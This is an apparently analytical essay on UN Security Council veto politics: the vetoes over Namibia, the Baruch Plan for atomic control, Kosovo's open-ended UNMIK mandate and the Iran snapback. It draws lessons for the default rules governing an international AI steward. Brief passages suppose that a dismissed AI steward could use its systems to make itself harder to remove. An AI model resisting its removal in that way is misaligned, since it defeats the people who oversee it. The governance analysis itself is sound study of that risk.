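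On 21 June 1971, the Court found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia immediately. It also found, by 11 to 4, that other UN members had to treat South Africa's presence there as illegal and avoid any dealings that supported it. For example, they could not make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, though they could still recognise Namibian birth and marriage certificates. According to the International Court of Justice's *I.C.J. Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States* (1971), the two judges who opposed the first finding were Fitzmaurice, from Britain, and Gros, from France.

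This was a nearly complete legal victory for removal. But the Court noted that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it", and South Africa rejected the opinion.

### Ten drafts, three vetoes each

South Africa had no permanent seat and therefore no veto, but Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. The votes below come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025).

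| Date | Subject | Drafts vetoed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 1974 | South Africa's expulsion from the UN | 1 | 10 |
| 6 June 1975 | Namibia | 1 | 10 |
| 19 October 1976 | Namibia | 1 | 10 |
| 31 October 1977 | South Africa | 3 | 10 each |
| 30 April 1981 | Namibia | 4 | 9, 9, 11 and 12 |

All ten drafts had the nine votes they needed and failed only because of vetoes. In the Pacific case, critics of the United States never had enough votes for a veto to matter.

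The three governments explained their vetoes in the 1975 debate. In December 1974, the Council had unanimously demanded that South Africa begin to withdraw, and had promised to consider "appropriate measures" if it did not. South Africa replied by offering talks and stating that all options were open to the inhabitants. Guyana, Iraq, Mauritania, Cameroon and Tanzania then proposed a resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Council to order sanctions once it finds a threat to international peace. The resolution would have made an arms embargo against South Africa compulsory.

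None of the three defended the occupation. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *1829th Meeting* (1975), Japan's delegate said that every member agreed the occupation was illegal. Ivor Richard of Britain said that South Africa should leave, but that the situation did not threaten international peace and that sanctions were inappropriate while South Africa was offering talks. John Scali of the United States also saw no threat to peace when "the wrongdoer" had offered discussions. Louis de Guiringaud of France said that most of the draft's condemnations were justified but would probably harden South Africa's attitude.

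The three had discussed an alternative with the other members. It would have demanded that South Africa withdraw urgently and created a committee to negotiate free elections under UN supervision. South Africa would have had to announce the election date by July 1976. The Council would have met again by 15 October 1975 to review South Africa's compliance and, if necessary, consider further measures. The sponsors of the other draft did not accept the alternative. Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania asked what a unanimous threat was worth if the Council answered defiance with another deadline. He also said the members had negotiated under the prospect of a triple veto from the start.

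Salim credited France with some consistency, since it was still selling weapons to South Africa. He read out a Reuters report that South Africa, "one of France's best arms clients", already had more than 50 French Mirage fighter-bombers and was about to buy three attack submarines. Abdul Minty of the British Anti-Apartheid Movement had earlier shown the Council a South African government magazine with a photograph of a French-made helicopter on military patrol in Namibia. De Guiringaud answered that France prohibited any arms sales that would violate its principles.

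Salim was more puzzled by the British and American governments, which said they sold South Africa no arms but would not make the embargo compulsory. Richard repeated that the Council should first test South Africa's offer of talks, and added that defying the Council did not in itself create a threat to peace. Another likely reason is that finding a threat to peace could have led to economic sanctions, which would have cost both countries far more than an arms embargo they already claimed to observe. The British government's own summary in Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, fits this reading, because it attributed the vetoes of 1975 and 1976 to the mandatory sanctions that the drafts would have imposed. Britain had opposed the 1974 expulsion because it wanted the UN to include every state.

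Security Council Report notes that all three had strong economic ties with South Africa and often argued that punishing it would be counterproductive. They also had interests in Namibia. The British company Rio Tinto-Zinc ran the Rössing uranium mine, which supplied Britain's nuclear industry, and American companies held large stakes in the copper mines at Tsumeb. The three governments may have sincerely believed that sanctions would backfire, as some opponents of apartheid did, but that belief alone doesn't easily explain the pattern of votes. Britain and France let the Council declare South Africa's presence illegal, which required little of them, and used their vetoes when a draft would have obliged them to give something up.

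### The arms embargo of 1977

The best evidence that Britain, France and the United States did not simply protect South Africa is their vote on 4 November 1977. Four days after vetoing three drafts on South Africa, they joined a unanimous vote for a compulsory arms embargo. According to Security Council Report, the Council imposed only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, this one and an earlier one on Southern Rhodesia, a British colony where a white minority had seized power. Both targeted governments that had friends among the Western permanent members.

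South Africa's conduct had made protecting it more embarrassing. Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, had died in September of injuries suffered in police custody, and in October the government banned many opposition groups and closed the main Black newspaper. The embargo led at least one patron, France, to cancel the submarine sale, and Pakistan bought two of the boats instead.

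The three Western permanent members conceded little else. The resolution covered weapons but not trade or investment. The Council based it on a narrow finding that South Africa's acquisition of arms, rather than apartheid or the occupation of Namibia, was the threat to peace. South Africa had also built up its own arms industry, and it fought in Namibia and Angola for another eleven years under the embargo. When the Council took up Namibia again in April 1981, the three vetoed all four draft resolutions.

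### How South Africa left

The plan that eventually brought independence came from the same three governments and two other Council members at the time, Canada and West Germany. In 1977 the five began negotiating with South Africa and the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), which was fighting for independence. Their plan called for a ceasefire and UN-supervised elections, and the Council endorsed it in Resolution 435 in September 1978. South Africa accepted it in principle and then delayed for ten years. From 1981 the Reagan administration supported South Africa's demand that Cuban troops first leave neighbouring Angola, where they were helping the government fight rebels and the South African army.

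By 1988 the war had become much more expensive for South Africa. Its offensive around the Angolan town of Cuito Cuanavale had stalled, and Cuban forces were advancing towards the Namibian border. Foreign banks had cut off new credit in 1985, and the US Congress had imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto. The Soviet Union, which was paying for much of the other side's war, wanted to reduce its commitments abroad. After American mediation, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement on 22 December 1988 under which Cuba would withdraw from Angola and South Africa would carry out Resolution 435.

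UN soldiers, police and civilian observers supervised the transition, while South African officials still ran the territory and organised the election. SWAPO won 57% of the vote in November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990. South Africa kept the port of Walvis Bay until 1994.

The UN deserves much of the credit for how South Africa left Namibia, but rather little for when it left. It supplied a plan that everyone could accept when the course of the war changed, and its presence made the election credible. The 1966 termination also kept the territory from becoming legally South African. Governments that wanted to trade with Namibia or recognise the administrations that South Africa set up there had to take the Court's opinion into account. But South Africa left 23 years after the termination, when staying had become too great a burden, and under an agreement that it signed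 itself.

Adopting the ten drafts might not have brought the date forward. The Council imposed comprehensive economic sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1968 without a veto, and its white-minority government still lasted until 1979. South Africa and Portugal kept trading with it, and from 1971 to 1977 the United States imported Rhodesian chrome under an act of Congress, although it had voted for the sanctions. South Africa would probably have been more vulnerable, since it had no larger neighbour to supply it and relied heavily on Western banks. But the sanctions would have depended on Britain, France and the United States, the states that least wanted them. Supporters of a council with vetoes can fairly point out that outvoting these three would not have made them willing to enforce the sanctions.

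### Why one patron is enough

Britain, France and the United States protected South Africa even though they publicly called its position unlawful. They also had different reasons for protecting it. France stood to lose arms sales, while Britain and the United States were more worried about wider sanctions.

Having several patrons also gave South Africa some protection. France last joined the vetoes in April 1981, ten days before François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the presidency. SCProcedure lists seven more drafts that Britain and the United States vetoed together between 1985 and 1988, on Namibia, South Africa and South African attacks on neighbouring countries. France abstained on all seven. Even if two of the three patrons had changed sides, the third could still have blocked the drafts alone.

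A company running advanced AI for humanity could gain this kind of protection without a seat on the council that supervises it. It might build military systems for one permanent member, place its data centres and jobs in another, and give a third cheap access to its models. Each of those governments could sincerely condemn the company's conduct and still find a reason to oppose dismissing it. A rule barring stewards from voting in their own cases would not prevent this, because the company, like South Africa, would have no vote on the council.

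Moving the dismissal itself to a body without vetoes would help somewhat more. After the General Assembly ended the mandate, Britain, France and the United States could block sanctions but could not restore South Africa's legal authority. An AI steward dismissed this way would lose its right to run the systems, and banks, chip suppliers and foreign governments would have a legal reason to stop dealing with it. But it would still have the systems, and unlike a colonial administration, it might be able to use them to make itself harder to remove.

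## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an attempt to control a dangerous technology without a veto

In June 1946, when the UN Charter was less than a year old, the United States proposed that an international agency own and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. No great power could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the agency's rules. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, diplomats had never before sought worldwide control of a scientific discovery. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed in the Security Council.

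### From warning to punishment

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. A board of consultants drafted a scheme for the US government. David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency, led the board, and its best-known member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department revised the draft, and the government released it in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

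The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work, because most of the steps towards peaceful atomic power are also steps towards a bomb. They wanted an international authority to do all the dangerous work itself. The mere existence of a plant for such work outside the authority's control would then be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed.

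One member of the group imagined the ruler of an invented country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to seize a plant. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb, and in that time the other countries could go to war with conventional weapons. The report did not discuss punishment, which the consultants considered a political question.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning was too little and wanted to add penalties. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this, arguing that absolute security was unattainable. Generals Eisenhower and Spaatz and Admiral Nimitz also gave their views, but only Spaatz supported the idea. Truman eventually approved both adding the penalties and removing the veto over them.

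The plan's rejection of a veto reversed the position the United States had taken at San Francisco a year earlier. Wu attributes the change partly to the bomb's destructive power and partly to distrust of Moscow. American officials thought the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator, and Soviet delegates were already using the veto often.

### What Baruch asked for on 14 June

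Baruch told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb fuel, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge because otherwise it might not recognise cheating. States could still operate research reactors and, to some extent, power stations under licence.

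The Authority would have been a steward with enormous power. An equivalent for AI might own the largest data centres, train the most capable models and license everyone else's smaller models.

Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its full know-how only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Baruch said that the Authority's charter should set out the stages, but he gave no dates. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which would reveal Soviet resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would lose little by abandoning the process halfway.

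Baruch then listed five violations that called for serious, swift and certain penalties:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material fit for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. running dangerous projects without a licence or against its terms.

Baruch said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" against the destructive use of atomic energy. He added that the veto concerned him only as it affected this problem. The permanent members would therefore have kept it for conventional wars, UN membership and everything else the Council decides.

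Under a later American memorandum, the Security Council would still decide how to respond to a violation, but without a veto. The Authority would take its own administrative decisions, and the Council could enforce its rulings on lesser matters as questions of procedure, which were already exempt from the veto. The memorandum also suggested widening the meaning of "armed attack" so that states could act in self-defence against some preparations for atomic war. American delegates argued that these proposals left the Charter intact, because states would freely accept the exception to the veto by signing the treaty.

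Baruch's speech contained no procedure for dismissing the Authority. Under his plan, the Council could punish a state that seized one of the Authority's plants, and no member could veto the punishment. But if the Authority's staff favoured one state, the speech offered the others no remedy beyond whatever limits the Authority's charter might contain.

### The Soviet reply

Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the American order.

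| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A working system of control | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When would the United States destroy its bombs? | At a later stage, with no date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The Authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators? | The Security Council, with no veto | States under their own laws, and the Security Council with the veto intact |

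He commented directly on only one part of the American plan. He said that attempts to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members were "incompatible with the interests of the United Nations". In July he added that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in their separate parts.

Gromyko explained the Soviet objection most plainly in the Security Council in March 1947. According to a press report of the speech, Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said that the majority on the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's "benevolent attitude". He refused to let such a body interfere in his country's economic life, and he insisted that only the Security Council, where the veto applied, should punish violators.

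He was right about the votes. Four weeks later, his amendment to the American trusteeship over the Pacific islands received only his own vote in the Council. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the delegation, also distrusted the steward itself, writing in 1946 that any international control organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

Baruch saw the veto as a way for a guilty state to escape punishment, while Gromyko saw it as the only protection an innocent state would have against a hostile majority. Either could have been right about a particular case. A state that expects to be in the minority has good reason to worry that it will be wrongly punished, or that a steward that treats it fairly will be wrongly removed. A promise that the majority will act only on good evidence will not reassure it much.

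### Ten votes to none

Delegates from France, the Netherlands and Australia tried to postpone the quarrel by steering the talks towards technical questions, where agreement seemed easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. By December Baruch wanted a decision. Gromyko asked for time to study the American text, and Baruch gave him three days, according to Time's *Atomic Age*.

On 30 December the Commission adopted its first report, including its recommendation that no state should have a veto over punishments. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

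The Commission could only make recommendations, and it reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any plan to limit the veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the Commission, which produced a second report that September. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted deadlock.

In June 1948 the United States asked the UN Security Council to approve the reports, and the Soviet Union vetoed the draft resolution. In that debate, the Ukrainian delegate said that suspending the Commission's work, as the United States proposed, would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. The Assembly kept the talks going until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

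### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

A defender of vetoes could argue that Baruch lost the Soviet Union, the member the plan needed most, by insisting on abolishing the veto over punishments. Wu offers some support for this view, citing the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought Moscow saw the clause as an attack on the whole postwar settlement. The clause also let the Soviet Union reject the plan on principle without having to discuss mines, plants and inspectors.

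Bechhoefer also thought American negotiators missed a chance in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans did not pursue the proposal. Asking which cases it covered might have moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive question of the control body's powers.

However, the Soviet archives suggest that a softer clause on the veto would have changed little. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within "the Security Council system". David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, reviews Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* and warns that Stalin's care over such wording does not mean he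 thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

The United States was hardly more willing to disarm. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that nobody else could arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the work of several historians that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials believed that the American monopoly would last for years and gave them leverage over Moscow, so they saw little need to trade it away.

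The order of the stages would have been an obstacle even between more willing governments. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs in the meantime. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found the sites American bombers would need to hit in a war, and some American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

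Neither government would have accepted the other's plan, even with its own preferred rule on vetoes. If Baruch had dropped his clause and left the veto alone, the Soviet Union would still have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's plan, which kept the veto, would have required the United States to destroy its atomic weapons before anyone had agreed on how to check for Soviet ones.

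Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", with several causes each enough to produce it. They think agreement would have required something like a different Soviet leader, less conflict in Europe and Asia, or two sides with equal forces. This seems the better reading, because although the veto clause worsened the talks and gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse, the evidence doesn't show that dropping the clause would have brought the Soviet Union in.

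### A veto that might not have mattered

Several American critics thought Baruch's fight over the veto was useless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and nobody would wait for a vote. Wallace argued similarly in September 1946 that once one state violated the treaty, the others could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war. *Time* added that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment.

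These arguments are strong when the target is a great power with an army, but weaker when it is an agency that a council wants to dismiss. The agency has no army, and a veto would leave its suppliers and host governments without a legal reason to cut it off. The consultants' idea of spreading the plants among many countries could limit what a patron can protect. If an AI steward's data centres were in ten states, one patron could keep only its own share running after a dismissal, although that share might still be dangerous.

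### Will great powers join a body that can punish them?

The Baruch Plan is a poor test of whether great powers will give up a veto, because the American and Soviet governments were at odds over so much else. What the United States did before and after the plan is better evidence. It insisted on a veto over the use of its own forces in 1945 and on a consent clause for its Pacific trusteeship in 1947. In 1946 it offered to give up a veto it did not expect to need, since most members of the Security Council were friendly to it.

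The nuclear rules that the great powers eventually accepted constrained them much less than the Baruch Plan would have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested atomic weapons keep them, and those five are the permanent members of the Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects other states' nuclear plants and reports violations to the Council, where the veto applies.

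*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts this relative success with the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux thinks a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

Great powers do sometimes let others judge them when less is at stake. The United States and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels can authorise other members to retaliate against them. But the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

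A council that could only dismiss an AI agency would ask less of the great powers than Baruch did, because it could not order sanctions or war against them. The great powers might therefore accept a majority vote on dismissal even if they refused one on punishment. Skobel'tsyn's worry would remain, since the same majority would probably choose the agency's successor.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

Some recent writers on AI want to revive the plan, and others take its failure as a reason to try something smaller. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Trustless Computing Association, called for a "Baruch Plan for AI" in June 2024. His *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* proposes an international AI authority and a shared laboratory that would cost at least $15 billion. He considers the absence of a veto one of the original plan's crucial features and wants the new treaty to be made without vetoes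 as well.

As few as seven states would first agree on rules for electing an assembly, which would then write the treaty. Guerreschi's model is the US constitution, which took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. China and the United States could join only together. He accepts that the authority would eventually need them, but wants their approval to come last, so that neither can block the process at the start.

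This avoids the problem of 1946, when the plan had to pass through the Security Council, but it doesn't make the two leading AI powers any more willing to join. Guerreschi hopes to attract them by first recruiting countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the AI industry.

His assembly would also give more votes to rich, populous and powerful states until poorer countries catch up in literacy and internet access. Depending on the majority required, one country could hold enough votes to block a decision alone, which would be a de facto veto. For example, if a decision needed 75% of the votes, a country with 26% could block it.

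*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) shares Baruch's aim but does not propose the global monopoly he wanted. It draws on the nuclear inspection system and notes that states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves or their allies from sanctions. It therefore recommends that AI governance include ways to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves.

Other writers put more weight on what states will accept. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes from the plan's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity, and that AI agreements should make it easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's essay on superintelligence, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Without a monopoly there would be no single steward to remove,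 but each government would still have to decide what to do about the companies on its own territory.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways AI differs from the atomic bomb. Private companies develop most of it, other states find it harder to monitor, and its military value may keep rising, whereas extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. These differences make an agency like the one Baruch proposed harder to build, and they give a state that fears falling behind more reason to insist on a veto over who runs it.

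## Kosovo and the Iran sanctions: what happens when the council cannot agree

Great powers that refuse to give up their vetoes may still agree on what happens by default when the council deadlocks. The Security Council has tried opposite defaults. In 1999 it created a UN administration in Kosovo that continues until the Council votes to end it, and the mission is still there. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participating state could complain of a serious breach, and relief from UN sanctions would then end unless the Council voted to continue it. The relief ended this way in September 2025.

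### A twelve-month mission in its twenty-eighth year

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. After a year of fighting between Yugoslav forces and Albanian guerrillas, NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999 without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Yugoslavia then agreed to withdraw its troops from the province. On 10 June the Council adopted a resolution on what would replace them, by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining.

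The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244 (1999)* assigned peacekeeping in Kosovo to a NATO-led force and "interim administration" to UN officials. The officials had to run basic public services, maintain law and order, organise elections, help settle Kosovo's future status, and hand over their powers to local institutions as these developed. Few international bodies have ever held as much power over a population as the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). Its first regulation gave its head all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts.

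The Council established the mission for 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Most peacekeeping missions have a mandate of six or 12 months that lapses without a new vote. Western governments had just seen a mission end this way. In February 1999, 13 members of the Council voted to extend a small UN force in neighbouring Macedonia, whose government wanted it to stay. Russia abstained and China vetoed the extension, saying the country was now stable. Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a month earlier. The force closed a few weeks before hundreds of thousands of refugees from Kosovo crossed the border.

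A veto could not end UNMIK, because closing the mission would take a new Security Council resolution. Russia, for example, can keep it open for as long as it likes by vetoing any such resolution.

### Caron's reverse veto

The American international lawyer David Caron called this power to stop the Council from ending a measure a "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

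Iraq was one of Caron's main examples. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with it and set no expiry date. Caron worried about the Council's legitimacy. Members who vote for a measure expect to share control over it, but one permanent member can keep it in force after all the others have changed their minds. States that foresee this may hesitate to approve the next measure. Later events in Iraq supported his concern. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or lift the sanctions, but the United States and Britain did not. Most of the sanctions stayed in force until May 2003, after those two countries had invaded Iraq.

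Caron's remedy was for the Council to decide, when it adopted a measure, how that measure would end. The resolution could include an expiry date, so that the measure would lapse unless members renewed it, or a special voting rule for ending it. Expiry dates later became common. In May 2000, for instance, the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, then let it lapse.

The Macedonian case shows the drawback of this remedy. An expiry date lets any permanent member end a measure that everyone else wants to keep, even if that member has no complaint about the measure itself. The United States supported the UN police mission in Bosnia but vetoed its renewal in June 2002 because it wanted to protect peacekeepers from prosecution by the new International Criminal Court. Thirteen members had voted for the renewal. Within two weeks the Council asked the court not to investigate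 or prosecute peacekeepers from non-member states for a year, and it extended the mission the same day.

### Kosovo after the declaration of independence

By 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, had concluded that Kosovo should become independent under international supervision. Western members of the Council circulated drafts that would have ended UNMIK's role. Russia, which backed Serbia's claim to the province, made clear that it would veto them, and the sponsors dropped them that July.

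Kosovo's assembly declared independence on 17 February 2008. The United States, Britain and France soon recognised the new state, while Russia and China did not. Serbia wanted the UN to declare the decision void. The Council could not agree to do that or to replace Resolution 1244, so the default applied and the mission's legal mandate stayed as it was in 1999.

UNMIK lost its actual power in 2008. In June, a new constitution took effect that gave Kosovo's government the powers UNMIK had been exercising. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon responded by shrinking and reorganising the mission without a new resolution, and in December an EU mission took over most of its work with the police and courts. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law, but also that Resolution 1244 was still in force. UNMIK therefore still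 had the authority to govern Kosovo but no longer did so, whereas South Africa ran Namibia for 23 years after losing the right to.

Peter Due, who took over UNMIK in January 2026, had worked in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, during the mission's first year. In Due (2026), *Security Council Briefing on UNMIK*, he said the region had made "remarkable progress" since then. The mission now reports to the Council and tries to build trust between Albanians, Serbs and smaller communities. The United Nations' *Kosovo* (2026), a transcript of the April meeting where Due spoke, lists projects the mission supports, including a multi-ethnic centre in Pristina, a mobile science laboratory for girls in rural areas, and a documentary about the divided city of Mitrovica.

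The American representative told the same meeting that UNMIK had about 300 civilian staff and eight military officers, and no longer played a meaningful part in government, security or mediation. Her government wanted to close the mission and considered a planned budget cut of 8.6%, or about $4 million, too small. Kosovo's foreign minister, who said that 121 countries recognised his state, agreed that the mission had completed its work. He suggested turning it into an office that would help Kosovo join the UN.

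Serbia's foreign minister called UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, indispensable. He said 137 ethnically motivated incidents had occurred in Kosovo in 2025, and that the mission was a key guarantee of the rights of Serbs there. Russia rejected any cut in the mission's budget or staff, and China asked for adequate funding. Both countries also have a wider interest in Resolution 1244, which they cite as the legal basis for treating Kosovo as part of Serbia.

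Even without Russia's veto, the Council might not have the votes to close UNMIK. Of the fifteen Council members who spoke in April, only the United States called for closure. France recognises Kosovo but still backed the mission, Britain wanted a strategic review, and most of the elected members praised UNMIK's work. Some of them might have spoken differently if closure had been a real possibility. According to Sufaj (2026), in *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*, the permanent members had hardly changed their positions by October.

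The default still matters, because the United States could have closed UNMIK alone if the mission had needed yearly renewal. Under Resolution 1244, the United States needs eight more votes to close it and no veto from Russia or China. An open-ended mandate therefore protects a steward against a hostile great power as well as a hostile majority.

The beneficiaries in Kosovo disagree about whether this is good for them, so the case doesn't settle the question. The elected government wants the mission to leave, while many Kosovo Serbs trust UN officials more than that government. UNMIK is now small and mostly writes reports and runs community projects, so it does limited harm if it stays too long. The same sentence in Resolution 1244 would matter much more if UNMIK still controlled the courts and police.

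### How the Iran snapback worked

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium, and the Council would lift its sanctions once inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed the first steps. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231.

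The United States and its European allies worried about what would happen if Iran cheated later. Restoring the sanctions in the usual way would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators avoided this by changing the question that the Council would vote on. Their procedure, which diplomats called the "snapback", had these steps:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. It should already have tried to resolve the matter through the deal's own dispute procedure.
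2. The notification starts a period of thirty days. If no member proposes a resolution within the first ten, the Council's president has to do so.
3. The Council votes on whether to *continue the sanctions relief*. The usual voting rules apply, including the veto.
4. If the draft passes, the relief continues.
5. If it fails for any reason, or if the Council does nothing, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

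Britain, France or the United States could therefore complain about Iran and then veto continued sanctions relief. Germany could also complain, but without a seat on the Council it could end the relief only if another country used its veto or too few members voted to continue it. Neither Russia nor China could keep the relief in place on its own.

Both countries voted for this arrangement, which is surprising given how firmly Moscow had defended the veto in 1946. They got an end to the existing sanctions, and the snapback applied to only one country and one agreement. It would also expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The Russian delegate, Vitaly Churkin, welcomed the deal's "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements, and ten years later his government accused the Europeans of bypassing those filters.

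The first attempt to use the snapback failed. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration notified the Council of Iranian breaches, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected that a state that had left the deal could not use its procedures. The Council's presidents declined to put a draft resolution to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other country applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

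### The votes of September 2025

By 2025 Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years and had enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 August, seven weeks before the snapback was due to expire, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council. They offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They did not think Iran did enough to meet these conditions.

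The Council voted twice before the thirty days ran out.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to April 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

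Both drafts were five votes short, so the three Western vetoes made no difference. The outcome depended on what happened by default if a draft failed. If the Council had been voting on whether to impose new sanctions, the nine members who voted against the relief could have supplied the nine votes needed, but Russia or China would have vetoed the resolution. Because the Council was voting on the relief instead, the same division among its members let the sanctions take effect.

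Russia and China rejected that result. They argued that the European states' notification was invalid because those states had failed to keep their own promises under the deal and had not properly used its dispute procedure. On 18 October they joined Iran in a letter declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had no further business with Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments replied that the older resolutions were binding again. The European Union had already restored its sanctions on 29 September.

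In 2026 Russia and China still did not recognise the sanctions, while the United States and European governments applied them. The old panel of experts that monitored compliance had worked on yearly mandates, the last of them from 2015, and setting up a panel again required a new resolution. Russia and China vetoed the draft in September 2026. They had been unable to block the return of the sanctions, but an ordinary veto was enough to keep the Council from monitoring compliance.

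The snapback did not restore inspections either. In November 2025 Iran formally ended an arrangement to resume inspections that it had made with the IAEA in Cairo two months earlier. Because two great powers refused to take part, the snapback could only partly cut off Iran's access to weapons and money, which some supporters would say was its main purpose.

The snapback restored sanctions resolutions from before 2015, which have no expiry date. The Council would need a new decision to lift them, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it. The snapback therefore also restored the reverse veto that Caron had warned about.

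### The same defaults for an AI steward

The international agency in the opening story favoured one great power. Its position depends on which of these rules its founding treaty contains.

| Rule in the treaty | What happens in a deadlock | What one veto-holder can do | Past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority lasts until the council revokes it | The steward stays | Protect the steward | Kosovo |
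| Authority lapses unless the council renews it | The steward goes on the expiry date | End the steward's authority on that date | Macedonia, 1999 |
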